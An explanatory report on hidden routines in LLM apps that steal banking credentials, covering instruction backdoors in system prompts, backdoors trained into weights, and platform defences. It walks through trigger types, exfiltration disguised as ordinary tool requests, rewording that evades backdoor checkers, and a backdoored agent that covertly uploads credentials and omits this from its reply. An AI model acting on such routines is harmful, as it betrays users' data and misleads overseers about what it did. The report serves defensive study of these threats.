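# Hidden routines in LLM apps that steal banking credentials, and how platforms can stop them

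## How third-party apps run on LLM platforms and what a hidden routine is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Several companies that run LLMs let outside people or firms, called builders, make products on them. The builder supplies instructions, reference files and connections to other software. The company, called the platform operator, hosts the product, sets the rules for it and offers it to its users. *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) calls these products LLM apps and gives OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze as examples of the stores that distribute them.

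Someone who talks to an LLM app therefore deals with both an operator, whose name is on the screen, and a builder, whose instructions the user normally cannot read. A hidden routine is concealed app behaviour that starts only under a certain condition. An app that contains one could give sound answers for months and then, when a conversation turns to a particular subject, ask for a bank login and pass it to a stranger. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this attack, but no publicly documented case is known to combine a hosted LLM app, a hidden trigger and stolen bank logins.

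### The parts of an app

An LLM app runs on a base model, a trained network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The builder writes a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that apply to every conversation, and can also upload knowledge files for the model to consult. A custom GPT, OpenAI's original kind of LLM app, can have up to 20 of these files, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, which advises builders to use them for reference material and to keep rules of behaviour in the instructions. Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web, running code and querying an outside server. Some assistants also have session memory, a store of facts about the user that they can look up later.

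When a user sends a message, the platform passes it to the model along with the system prompt, any relevant passages from the files and a description of the available tools. The model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function with particular inputs. The platform runs the function and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Anything the user has typed can therefore be included in the inputs of a tool call.

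Control over these parts, and sight of them, is split up roughly as follows.

| Part | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The company that trained it, often the platform operator | Whoever holds the weights; users see only its output |
| System prompt | The builder | The builder and the operator; normally not the user |
| Knowledge files | The builder | The builder and the operator; users see what the app quotes from them |
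| Built-in tools, such as web search | The operator | The operator; users see a short notice at most |
| Outside tools | Whoever runs the server, often the builder | The server's owner sees every request; the operator cannot see what happens inside the server |
| Session memory | The operator, with settings for the user | The user and the operator; some apps receive extracts |

The row on outside tools matters most for theft. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that builders cannot view users' conversations with their GPTs. But when a GPT uses an outside service, relevant parts of the user's input may go to that service, and OpenAI does not audit or control what happens to them there. ChatGPT may first ask the user to approve the request, depending on how the builder set up the GPT and the kind of action. A builder who owns the outside server therefore receives whatever the model puts into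 a request, even without access to the chat.

Custom GPTs start every conversation without memory of earlier ones. The newer connected apps, which link ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive or Slack, may use relevant context from the user's conversations, as well as saved memories if the user has Memory switched on, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. A connected app may therefore receive information that the user never typed for it.

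### Channels in and out

*Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of these risks, came soon after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. It identified five channels through which users and a custom GPT exchange data. The first is conversation. The second is files, which the builder or the user can provide and the app can alter and return. The network channel covers web searches and any sites the builder has specified. Operational commands are programs that run on a virtual computer attached to the session. Authentication lets the app act in an outside account, such as a calendar, after the user has logged in.

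Tao and colleagues listed 26 ways to attack through these channels and validated 19 of them at least partly on the real platform. In one simulated case, a user asked a grammar-checking GPT to correct some tax information. The GPT returned a corrected version but also copied the private data into a file, without any sign of this in its reply. ChatGPT's interface was little help to a wary user at the time, since it showed only the domain name of a site that the app contacted and only part of a search query. The researchers also disputed the notice that OpenAI then showed at the start of a chat, which said that GPTs could not view the user's chats, because a malicious GPT could easily take data during the conversation.

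Researchers traced part of the problem to how the platform passes instructions and user data to the model without firmly separating them, much as programs and data share one memory in an ordinary computer. They proposed keeping the two in separate, secure environments, but this is hard to build because a language model takes in both as text.

### How apps work in late 2026

OpenAI has scheduled custom GPTs for retirement on December 11, 2026, with extensions into February 2027 for some workspaces. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the change affects every ChatGPT plan. Plugins will replace custom GPTs. A plugin can contain agent skills, an MCP server, or both, according to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that adds an ability to an assistant. An MCP server is a program that offers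 outside tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

Google is making a similar move. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire*, reported that Gems, Google's counterpart to custom GPTs, became read-only in personal accounts on November 17 and will disappear on December 17. Business customers keep theirs until at least March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams. The guide found no retirements on Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude, both of which now accept skill files. Google and Microsoft use the same file format for skills, so in principle a skill, including any hidden routine inside it, can move between assistants with little change.

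The earlier components remain under new names, with skills replacing the system prompt and knowledge files and MCP servers replacing outside tools, but some differences matter for security. A plugin's builder can run the MCP server on their own infrastructure, see the requests that reach it and change its behaviour independently of the rest of the plugin. Skills can contain code, and although ChatGPT scans uploaded skills before anyone can use them, OpenAI warns in *Skills in ChatGPT* that the scan should not replace the user's own review. Eligible users can also now set a task to run whenever a new email or Slack message arrives. An incoming email could therefore trigger a hidden routine, whereas in 2023 an attacker had to wait for the user to send a message.

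### Backdoors, triggers and prompt injection

In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, arrives. The trigger may be a rare word, a topic, a date or a whole situation. A backdoor trained into the model's parameters is called a weight backdoor. The model appears normal to a tester who does not know the trigger.

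Researchers usually measure a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden routine does what the attacker wanted. The false activation rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which the routine starts by mistake. A low false activation rate matters to an attacker as much as a high success rate, because a routine that often starts by mistake soon attracts complaints.

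Prompt injection is a different kind of attack. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* defines it as placing malicious instructions in content that a model is likely to process, such as a web page, to override the assistant's intended behaviour. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the model reads the instructions in outside data during a task. The attacker doesn't need to access the model's weights or train it, and only has to put text where the model will read it.

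A hidden routine in a system prompt, also called an instruction backdoor, is conditional like a backdoor and written in plain language like an injection. Tao and colleagues described an early form under the name "event triggered execution". In their one simulated example, a GPT checked the grammar of uploaded files but returned a malicious document when the user asked for changes to a Word file. The example shows that the idea can work, but not how reliably.

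An instruction backdoor is harder to defend against than an injection. Injected text appears where the model should find only data, so a defender can look for instructions there. A backdoor sits in the system prompt, where instructions are expected. A malicious builder has to override only the platform operator, whose rules and model training take precedence over the builder's instructions.

A legitimate app may contain dozens of conditional rules, so the conditional form does not reveal a hidden routine. OpenAI advises builders to write multi-step workflows as rules of the type "When X happens → do Y". Skills are themselves conditional. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model at first receives only a skill's name and description, and loads the full instructions when a request matches or the user calls for the skill. A reviewer therefore has to judge what each rule collects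 and where the information goes.

### Three attackers

A malicious builder has the most power, because they write the system prompt, choose the files and often run the server behind the tools. Someone who takes over an honest builder's account gains the same powers.

A model supplier can plant a backdoor in a model's weights before passing the model on to builders or operators who do not know about it. Their prompts, files and tools contain nothing malicious, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor. This attacker has no obvious way into ChatGPT, where OpenAI supplies the models and the builder of a GPT can only recommend one of them. The danger is greater for platforms and firms that get a model's weights from someone else.

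The third attacker controls no part of the app but plants text in a web page, email or shared document that a legitimate app will read. Tao and colleagues outlined one version, in which a malicious user extracts a GPT's instructions, learns how it rewords search queries, and prepares websites that those searches are likely to return to other users.

Their own classification is based on whether the app, the user or both are malicious. It covers the malicious builder and some of what an outsider can do. It leaves out the model supplier, which made sense when every custom GPT ran on OpenAI's own GPT-4.

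### Four stages, and a budgeting app

The attack has four stages: hide, start, capture and send out. In an invented example, a budgeting assistant in a public directory sorts spending into categories, sets savings targets and explains bank charges. It has a long set of instructions, a few files of money advice and one outside tool, which fetches exchange rates from the builder's server. The app works as advertised for nearly everyone who uses it.

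The builder hides the routine before anyone opens the app by adding an instruction to pages of ordinary guidance. The instruction applies only when a user mentions a missing payment, so a user who wants to spend less on groceries never triggers it, and neither does a reviewer who tries a handful of sample questions. Months later, a user says that a payment has gone missing. The app offers to look into it and asks the user to confirm some account details. After twenty minutes of good advice, the user types them in. The app then puts the details into its next request to the exchange-rate server, where the builder can read them. The user sees an exchange rate on the screen, or nothing unusual.

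Each stage depends on the one before, so an operator can prevent the theft by blocking any one of them. For instance, if the exchange-rate tool accepts only a pair of currency codes, a request to it can't include a password. Such limits on where an app may send data and what it may send are called egress control.

The other two attackers would find it harder to steal credentials through the same app. A model supplier could hide a routine in the weights that asks for the details, but the exchange-rate server belongs to the honest builder, so the supplier would need another way to get the details out. An outsider who planted instructions in a web page about savings accounts would have the same problem. Any of the three attackers could have the app reply with a link to a fake site, which would capture the details outside the platform. Tao and colleagues demonstrated links of this sort in a weather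 app.

The thief wants a banking credential, which is any information that lets its holder enter an account or pay from it. The four kinds that matter here are passwords, one-time codes, card numbers and session tokens. A password, together with a username, opens the account. A one-time code is a short number, valid for a few minutes at most, that the bank uses to confirm a login or a payment. A card number is usually useful only with its expiry date and validation code. A session token is a string that the bank's website gives the browser after login so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. Most people never see their session tokens, but the tokens may be stored in browser data that software on the same machine can read. These credentials differ in how much damage a thief can do with them, and for how long.

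OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins from collecting, soliciting or processing payment card data, passwords, one-time codes and other authentication secrets. The budgeting app would break this rule by asking for a password, even if its builder meant no harm. The guidelines also forbid plugin and tool descriptions that conceal behaviour. OpenAI tells users not to enter card numbers, validation codes or PINs into ChatGPT, and its *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* explicitly includes GPTs in that warning.

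An honest budgeting app has little reason to ask for a banking password, because under delegated access the bank grants the app permission directly. Some ChatGPT plugins already connect to financial accounts and can propose asset trades, but the user must confirm each trade in a step that the financial provider controls. A malicious app that a user has authorised to act in an account can still misuse that permission without learning the password, a risk that Tao and colleagues raised in connection with calendars and email.

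## Hidden instructions in an app's own prompt

The easiest place to hide a routine is the system prompt, where the builder of the budgeting app put theirs. A builder can do this with a sentence or two of ordinary language, without training a model, writing code or finding a flaw in the platform.

### How one sentence changes the output

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole reply of T tokens is the product of these steps:

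P(w₁, …, w_T | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | w₁, prompt) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_(T−1), prompt)

Here, the prompt is everything the platform passes to the model, including the builder's instructions and the user's message. The weights determine how the probabilities depend on the prompt, and they are the same for every app that runs on that model. A builder who adds a sentence changes the prompt but not the weights, and the prompt appears in every term of the product. If the sentence applies only to missing payments, it hardly affects the reply to a question about groceries. When a user mentions a missing payment, the words the builder asked for become likely.

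A tampered system prompt can affect every later conversation, while an injection through a user's message affects that message and perhaps similar ones, as Guo and Cai (2025) point out in *System Prompt Poisoning*. They define a prompt as poisoned if, for some set of inputs, it always leads to a different output from the original prompt on the same model. The set can include every possible input or only a handful. For a hidden routine, it contains only the inputs that trigger the routine.

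Guo and Cai tested poisoned prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with tasks such as spam detection and logic questions. Plain malicious instructions worked on every model and every task. For example, when the prompt stated that all assertions were true, the model answered "True" to any assertion. They attribute this to the instructions being clear, easy to carry out and against no rule. They graded the attacks' effectiveness but did not report success rates. Their plain instructions also applied to all inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a model follows an instruction only when a specified condition is met.

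Even an honest builder's app can contain hidden instructions. Guo and Cai describe how an outsider could alter the app's prompt by exploiting a weakness in its software or in a library it depends on.

Users have little chance of noticing either kind of tampering. OpenAI describes a custom GPT's name, description and a few sample questions as user-facing, but not its instructions. A user therefore has to judge the app by its answers, which are normal until something triggers the routine. Skills are somewhat more open because the person who uploads one can read it first, as OpenAI advises.

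Replacing the model doesn't remove the routine either. When a model is no longer available, OpenAI automatically switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. The instructions stay in the app, and a newer model may follow them more reliably.

### The first study

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first to test instruction backdoors, in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who customises a model for a task and offers it to other firms, keeping the instructions secret, as honest builders do to protect their work. The attacker has no control over the underlying model.

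The study tested six models: LLaMA2, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each model classified short texts from five standard datasets of opinion sentences, text messages, news stories, encyclopedia-style entries and product reviews. The prompt consisted of a task description, a hidden instruction, four correctly labelled examples and the text to classify. The hidden instruction told the model to give a particular label whenever the trigger was present, whatever the text said.

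Zhang and colleagues used two measures. The first, accuracy on clean inputs, is the share of texts without the trigger that the model labels correctly, which they compared with the same model's accuracy under honest instructions. The second, the attack success rate, is the share of texts with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. This rate has to be compared with chance. With only two labels, a model that guesses at random gives the attacker's label half the time, so a success rate of 0.5 probably means the attack achieved nothing.

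The researchers used 800 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of sentences that express a positive or negative opinion. Without a hidden instruction, GPT-4 labelled 96.0% correctly. With a hidden instruction to label triggered sentences "negative", it labelled 96.1% of the clean sentences correctly and every triggered sentence "negative". With "positive" as the target, the figures were 96.0% and 100%. Someone who tested this app on hundreds of ordinary sentences would not notice the hidden instruction.

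The study did not report a false activation rate, but its accuracy figures provide some indirect evidence. If the routine had often started by mistake, GPT-4 would have mislabelled many clean sentences of the opposite kind, lowering its accuracy.

Other models followed the hidden instructions less reliably. In one test on product reviews with six possible labels, Mixtral gave the attacker's label to only 29% of triggered texts, compared with 17% by chance, while GPT-4 gave it to 97%. The attack generally worked better on larger models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their greater ability to follow instructions. This is awkward for model developers because customisation relies on the same ability. Training a model to resist conditional instructions would make it worse at following legitimate ones.

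A real app's prompt may be much longer than the 61 words of the basic test, so the researchers also put the hidden instruction in prompts of 357 and 1,084 words. GPT-4 still followed it every time, and Claude 3 did so 99% of the time even with the longest prompt. LLaMA2's rate fell from 97% to 48%, about chance. When the researchers asked what the longest prompt was for, GPT-4 described it as promoting an AI company and missed the backdoor.

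They then took the published instructions of a real writing assistant from the GPT Store and added a rule to refuse any text containing the trigger. When the assistant was asked to summarise 200 conversations, the rule worked 85% of the time. Its ordinary summaries were almost as good as before, scoring 0.372 compared with 0.374 without the rule on a measure of how many words they share with a reference summary. The researchers did not publish this app or any other, so none went through store review.

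### Word, structure and topic triggers

The results above all come from word triggers, where the researchers inserted a short, meaningless string at the start of a text. This kind of trigger suits an attacker who supplies the text. For example, a spammer who had tampered with a spam filter could add the string to their own messages. In the study, all six models labelled every such message legitimate. The trigger is of little use against someone who wants help with their bank account, because they write their own messages and have no reason to type the string.

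A structure trigger is a grammatical pattern, in this case a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. The researchers used software to rephrase the test sentences to fit this pattern. GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to 95% to 98% of the rephrased SST-2 sentences, but its accuracy on clean sentences fell from 96% to between 90% and 92%, possibly because some of them already had a similar structure. People often open sentences this way, so an app that used this trigger to steal bank details would also ask for them in conversations unrelated to banking.

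With a topic trigger, the attacker doesn't have to alter the text. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to judge whether texts were positive or negative, and added a hidden instruction to give a fixed answer for any text on a chosen subject, such as world news. In effect, the model had to classify each text by subject and then by sentiment. On the news dataset, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer for 93% to 100% of the stories on the chosen subject, and its accuracy on the other stories stayed within three percentage points of normal.

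The attack depends on the model recognising the subject. When the subject was legitimate text messages, as opposed to spam, GPT-4's success rate dropped to between 59% and 69%, not far above chance. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in telling the two kinds of message apart. A missing payment or a blocked card is probably much easier to recognise.

Topic triggers are the most worrying kind for banking. The user sets off the routine just by raising the subject, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the conversation. Because the user has just brought up their account, a question from the app about it will seem natural. A filter that looks for strange words in the user's message won't detect the trigger. However, reviewers can guess likely topics and test them, for example by asking a budgeting app about missing payments, whereas they would almost never guess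 a trigger that is a meaningless string.

Zhang and colleagues made models give wrong labels and, in some further tests, refuse requests or return a wrong number, but they did not steal any information, and the tests involved no real users. A thief would need the app to ask a question, get an answer and send it somewhere, possibly over a long conversation. Models may also be more likely to refuse, because asking for a password might break a rule they have learned, while giving a wrong label does not. GPT-4's 100% success rate was for a harmless-looking conditional rule, and a routine that steals credentials could succeed much less often.

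### Two defences and their failures

OpenAI had said that published GPTs would go through both human and automated review. Zhang and colleagues argued that with more than three million GPTs, people could not read all the instructions, so most of the review would be automated. They tested such a check on 198 real prompts from the GPT Store, with and without a word-trigger backdoor. They first had a model judge the intent of each prompt as a whole, then had it check each sentence for attempts to manipulate the output under certain conditions.

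| Model doing the checking | Backdoors caught, whole prompt | False alarms, whole prompt | Backdoors caught, by sentence | False alarms, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 64.1% | 47.0% | 69.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral | 52.5% | 21.7% | 72.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 25.3% | 100% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 25.3% | 100% | 7.7% |

Checking by sentence was clearly better, and the two OpenAI models caught every backdoor, but false alarms are a problem. Zhang and colleagues note that a false-alarm rate of 5.8% across three million GPTs would mean 174,000 honest apps wrongly flagged. If one app in 10,000 had a backdoor, the checker would catch all 300 of them, but only about one flag in 580 would be correct, and someone would have to sort through the rest. Conditional rules in honest apps may cause many of the false alarms.

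The test was also fairly easy. The researchers used the simplest kind of backdoor and did not disguise it. In the whole-prompt test, they assumed the platform already knew the attacker's wording, and they described that result as an upper limit on what a platform could achieve.

The second defence is for users, or for firms that build the app into their own products. They add a sentence before each input telling the model to ignore the special instruction and concentrate on the classification task. In most cases this did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but its effect on the attack varied widely. For topic triggers, average attack success on the models other than GPT-4 fell from 98.0% to 61.7%. The 98.0% figure is puzzling, because the study's main results give success rates of only 49% to 88% for the same setting on those models. For a word trigger on GPT-3.5, attack success fell only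 from 99.8% to 98.5%.

This defence would probably be weaker still in a real app. The researchers had put the backdoor under its own heading, and the defensive sentence referred to that heading, but a user who cannot see the prompt doesn't know what to tell the model to ignore. A classifier also has only one task to return to, while a budgeting assistant has many, which could well include looking into a missing payment.

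### Writing style as a trigger

Firms can also screen incoming text for triggers. ONION, an existing filter, looks for words that do not fit the text around them. Zhang and colleagues found that it caught 79% of the word triggers in SST-2 but only 17% of the structure triggers, and it cannot detect triggers based on topic.

An attacker can avoid this filter by using a text's style as the trigger instead of its topic. Wei, Fan and colleagues used this method in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (April 2026). They had a language model rewrite ordinary messages in six styles (biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step) without changing their meaning. The routine starts when the attacked model recognises the style.

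Wei and colleagues describe a company that answers customer support tickets with an AI assistant, whose supplier has hidden a system prompt in the model's configuration. When the attacker later sends a ticket written in the trigger style, the assistant adds the attacker's link to its reply. Staff may pass the reply on to customers or save it as a template. Wei and colleagues wrote the hidden prompts using a general-purpose dataset, without any support tickets, to reflect a supplier who doesn't know how buyers will use the model. In a separate attack, they trained style triggers into model weights.

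With the hidden prompt alone, GPT-4 inserted the link in 90% of tickets written in biblical style and in no ordinary tickets. Four of the other five styles had success rates between 84% and 92%, also without false activations, but the informal style reached only 60%. GPT-3.5 was erratic, with a success rate of 95% for the step-by-step style and 3% for the Shakespearean one. When the legal style was the trigger, it also inserted the link in 27% of ordinary tickets. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, never exceeded 41%. As in the 2024 study, the more capable model followed the hidden instructions more reliably.

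GPT-4 had no false activations, which is a strong result, but the test set had only 200 tickets, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an assistant that answered 10,000 tickets a day could put the link in 150 ordinary replies, and someone would soon notice.

On GPT-4, most of the style triggers worked about as well as a word trigger, which also reached 90%. On GPT-3.5, five of the six style triggers beat the word trigger, which reached only 44%, but they set off the routine by mistake more often. Style triggers were much harder to detect. Among the support tickets, the ONION filter flagged around 79% of those with a word trigger and at most 2.5% of those with a style trigger. It flagged 2% to 3% of clean tickets, so it was no help against style triggers.

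For stealing bank details, most of these styles have the same drawback as a meaningless string. Customers rarely write that way, for example in the language of the King James Bible, so the attacker would have to supply the text. Real customers do use informal and legal language, but a topic is still the more practical trigger for a thief because a style doesn't indicate whether the user has a bank problem. The payload in this study was a link, and the researchers collected no credentials.

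### Tests on newer models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, found that models newer than those in the 2024 study had still not learned to refuse such instructions. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3 on programming tasks. One of their attacks adapted the word trigger from Zhang and colleagues to code.

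The hidden instructions still worked. In one task, the instruction was to call code safe whenever the trigger was present, and the four models did so for an average of 97% of triggered samples, all of which contained a security flaw. In another, they inserted a link to a fake website in 95% of their comments on triggered code. The lowest rate was 47%, for a task that required writing insecure database queries. When Chen and colleagues ran the triggered inputs with honest instructions, the attacker's output appeared in at most 7.5% of cases. This shows that the hidden instruction caused the output, rather than some peculiarity of the trigger.

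Detection of plain backdoors has improved. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original instructions from the 2024 study, it flagged every backdoor with no false alarms. Asking the customised app itself whether it had a backdoor also exposed every one. However, the honest instructions in this test were clean versions of the same research prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used 198 prompts from real apps, with their quirks and conditional rules. The test therefore doesn't show how many honest apps GPT-5.4 would flag in a store.

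The improvement also disappeared when Chen and colleagues used an automated system to reword the hidden instructions. The checks then missed them 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and the model. The reworded instructions still worked, succeeding on average 93% and 95% of the time on the first two tasks. Three existing defences, including a version of ONION applied to the instructions, missed 40% to 80% of them on GPT-5.4. These tests all concerned programming, and none of them involved a hidden request for financial details. Such a request might be harder to disguise than a bad coding habit, or it might be easier in an app meant to discuss money.

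Chen and colleagues suggest a different check, which they have not yet tested. An auditor would extract the conditional rules from an app's instructions and write a pair of test messages for each, identical except that only one meets the condition. For the budgeting app, one message might mention a missing payment and the other a payment that arrived on time. If the app behaves unsafely only when the condition is met, a reviewer would investigate. The auditor wouldn't have to recognise the rule as malicious from its wording, which the other checks failed to do. But the auditor would still have to find the rule and continue the conversation long enough to see whether the app asks for account details.

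## Backdoors trained into a model's weights

An attacker can also train a hidden routine into a model's weights, where a reviewer who reads the app's instructions will not find it. Operators who download someone else's model therefore have to examine the model itself.

Malware scanners don't find this kind of backdoor either. They look for malicious code that an attacker has put in a model's files to run when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this familiar threat from a weight backdoor, which needs no malicious code.

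### How training creates a condition

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at a particular job. Each example pairs an input x with a desired response y. The training program adjusts the weights, written θ, in small steps to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(y | x)

The sum covers all the examples, and the loss falls as the model gives the desired responses a higher probability. To plant a backdoor, the attacker mixes ordinary examples with poisoned ones, whose inputs contain the trigger and whose responses include the malicious action. When two examples are identical except for the trigger and the action, the model can fit both only by making the action depend on the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the result as two behaviours in one model:

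P_θ(y | x) = P_attack(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and P_normal(y | x) otherwise

More training may not remove the attacker's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

### Back-Reveal: stealing what an assistant remembers

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used a weight backdoor to steal personal information. Their attack, Back-Reveal, works on assistants that have session memory and a tool that can contact outside servers. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant, and someone downloads it and connects it to these tools. When a user's question contains the trigger, the model answers it but also looks up the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in a request that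 resembles an ordinary search.

The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary terms from the assistant's subject. The terms can appear anywhere in the question. Users set off the routine themselves, as they do with a topic trigger in a system prompt.

The researchers tested three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters in three subject areas: live streaming, caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and studying AI. They used synthetic user data and ran the tool calls in an isolated environment. An attack counted as successful only if the model looked up the memory and then sent a request to the attacker's server.

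The attack success rate was between 94% and 99% in every combination of model, subject and trigger length. On 5,000 general questions, the false activation rate was about 1% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. The rate may be higher for a specialist assistant, because its users ask mostly about its subject and will often use some of the trigger terms by chance. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by about 1%.

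None of the three subjects was banking. The stored details were things like names, locations and contact information, so a real attack of this kind would get a bank password only if the assistant had already stored one that the user typed.

The attacker can also try to get the user to reveal more information. In Back-Reveal, the server's replies contain useful facts, worded to make the model ask the user a follow-up question. The replies contain no explicit instructions, so filters that look for instructions let most of them through. With one of two commercial-style filters, 81% to 87% of these replies reached the model, compared with 27% to 40% of replies that openly told it what to ask.

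### How much would leak over a whole conversation?

Zhang and Pei estimated how many fields of a ten-field user profile would leak over several turns. They calculated this from their single-turn results and did not measure it in conversations with real users. Their formula for the expected number of fields after T turns is:

E ≈ min(2 × (p + p² + … + p^T), 10), where p = c × a × d

Here, a is the attack success rate (0.97), d is the share of the server's replies that reach the model, and c is the probability that the user keeps cooperating and the trigger stays active. The 2 is the number of new fields that each successful turn is assumed to leak.

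The printed results for five turns do not match this formula. The right-hand column below uses the paper's rates, with d = 0.886, its value when replies only have to pass a relevance check.

| Cooperation (c) | Fields leaked, as printed | Fields leaked, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With the two security filters, the formula gives 6.1 and 5.2 fields at full cooperation. Part of the problem may be that the formula ends the attack at the first failed turn, while the accompanying text describes turns as independent attempts. Independent attempts would give up to 8.6 fields. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the full calculation, but the appendix does not contain it.

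The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but leakage falls steeply in both columns as users become less cooperative. Zhang and Pei call the full-cooperation figure an upper bound.

### SilentCall: a backdoor that waits for a date

Back-Reveal leaves almost no sign in the text the user sees, so Zhang and Pei recommend scanning models' tool use, among other controls. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a similar backdoor and tested ways to detect it.

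Their model is an agent that does programming tasks by running commands on the user's computer. Once the system date reaches a chosen year, it also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials. A date suits a patient attacker because the model can pass tests and build a good reputation before the routine starts. A tester could set the date forward to trigger the routine, but Pallakonda and colleagues note that an attacker could instead use any condition the model can read in its context, such as a region, an account or a topic.

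The researchers generated about 9,000 programming conversations and made two copies of each, identical except for the year and the extra command. They then fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, using three variants of the training method. All six models ran the malicious command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and on at most 0.6% of ordinary ones. The malicious command nearly always ran alongside the one the user wanted.

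In the main test, none of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result. The poisoned models had learned to omit it because the replies in their training examples came from the clean conversations, which contained no upload. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

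Across 161 training runs, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. About a thousand could be enough, so a large amount of clean training data doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors.

Ordinary benchmarks did not expose the backdoor because they average over ordinary requests, where the poisoned model behaves like a clean one. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a benign twin of each size on only the clean conversations. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its twin. On a test of whether models refuse requests appropriately, the poisoned models did better than their twins.

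### Three methods that caught SilentCall

Checking each tool call before it runs is the most widely usable method because it requires no access to the model's weights. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to rate calls as safe, warning or critical. It was trained on a separate set of tool calls that did not include the malicious command. It took 4 milliseconds per call and caught every malicious one, but it also flagged 16% of legitimate calls, which would make an agent tiresome to use.

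They therefore sent the critical calls to a language model that read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified each one. This reduced false alarms to 1.73% and still caught every malicious call. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 17 of them blocked or held for review. The average delay rose to about half a second because 43% of calls needed the second check. A commercial model in the same role produced fewer false alarms (0.67%) but took two seconds per call, while a very small model missed two malicious calls that the classifier had caught.

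All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor caught that command consistently in many conversations. Back-Reveal's requests resemble searches, so the classifier might not flag them as dangerous, and the second model would then never receive them.

A firm that holds the weights can also sample the model at high temperature. Temperature is a setting, T, that controls how much chance there is in the choice of the next token. If the model gives token i a score z_i, then:

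P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, which can cause a backdoored model to produce the malicious action even without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models produced the upload command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the benign twins never produced it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, an auditor would need only about 150 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

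The auditor still has to recognise the command. The researchers searched for the exact command because they had written it themselves. They suggest that their classifier could recognise an unknown command, but they have not tested this.

The third method measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. For each block of weights, Pallakonda and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of values in the fine-tuned and base models. Across all blocks, the maximum gap was 2.2 times as large in the smaller poisoned model as in its benign counterpart, and 1.5 times as large in the bigger poisoned model as in its counterpart.

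This audit is much harder to use in practice. The larger model's benign twin moved further from its base than the poisoned smaller model did from its own, so no single threshold would work for both. An auditor therefore has to train a benign twin for each suspect model, which requires similar clean data and knowledge of how the publisher trained the suspect. A dishonest publisher can lie about how it trained the model, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how large an error the audit could tolerate.

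### Searching for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that doesn't need a backdoor-free version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects the output under 510 sampling settings. Some of the output reproduces poisoned examples, often including the trigger.

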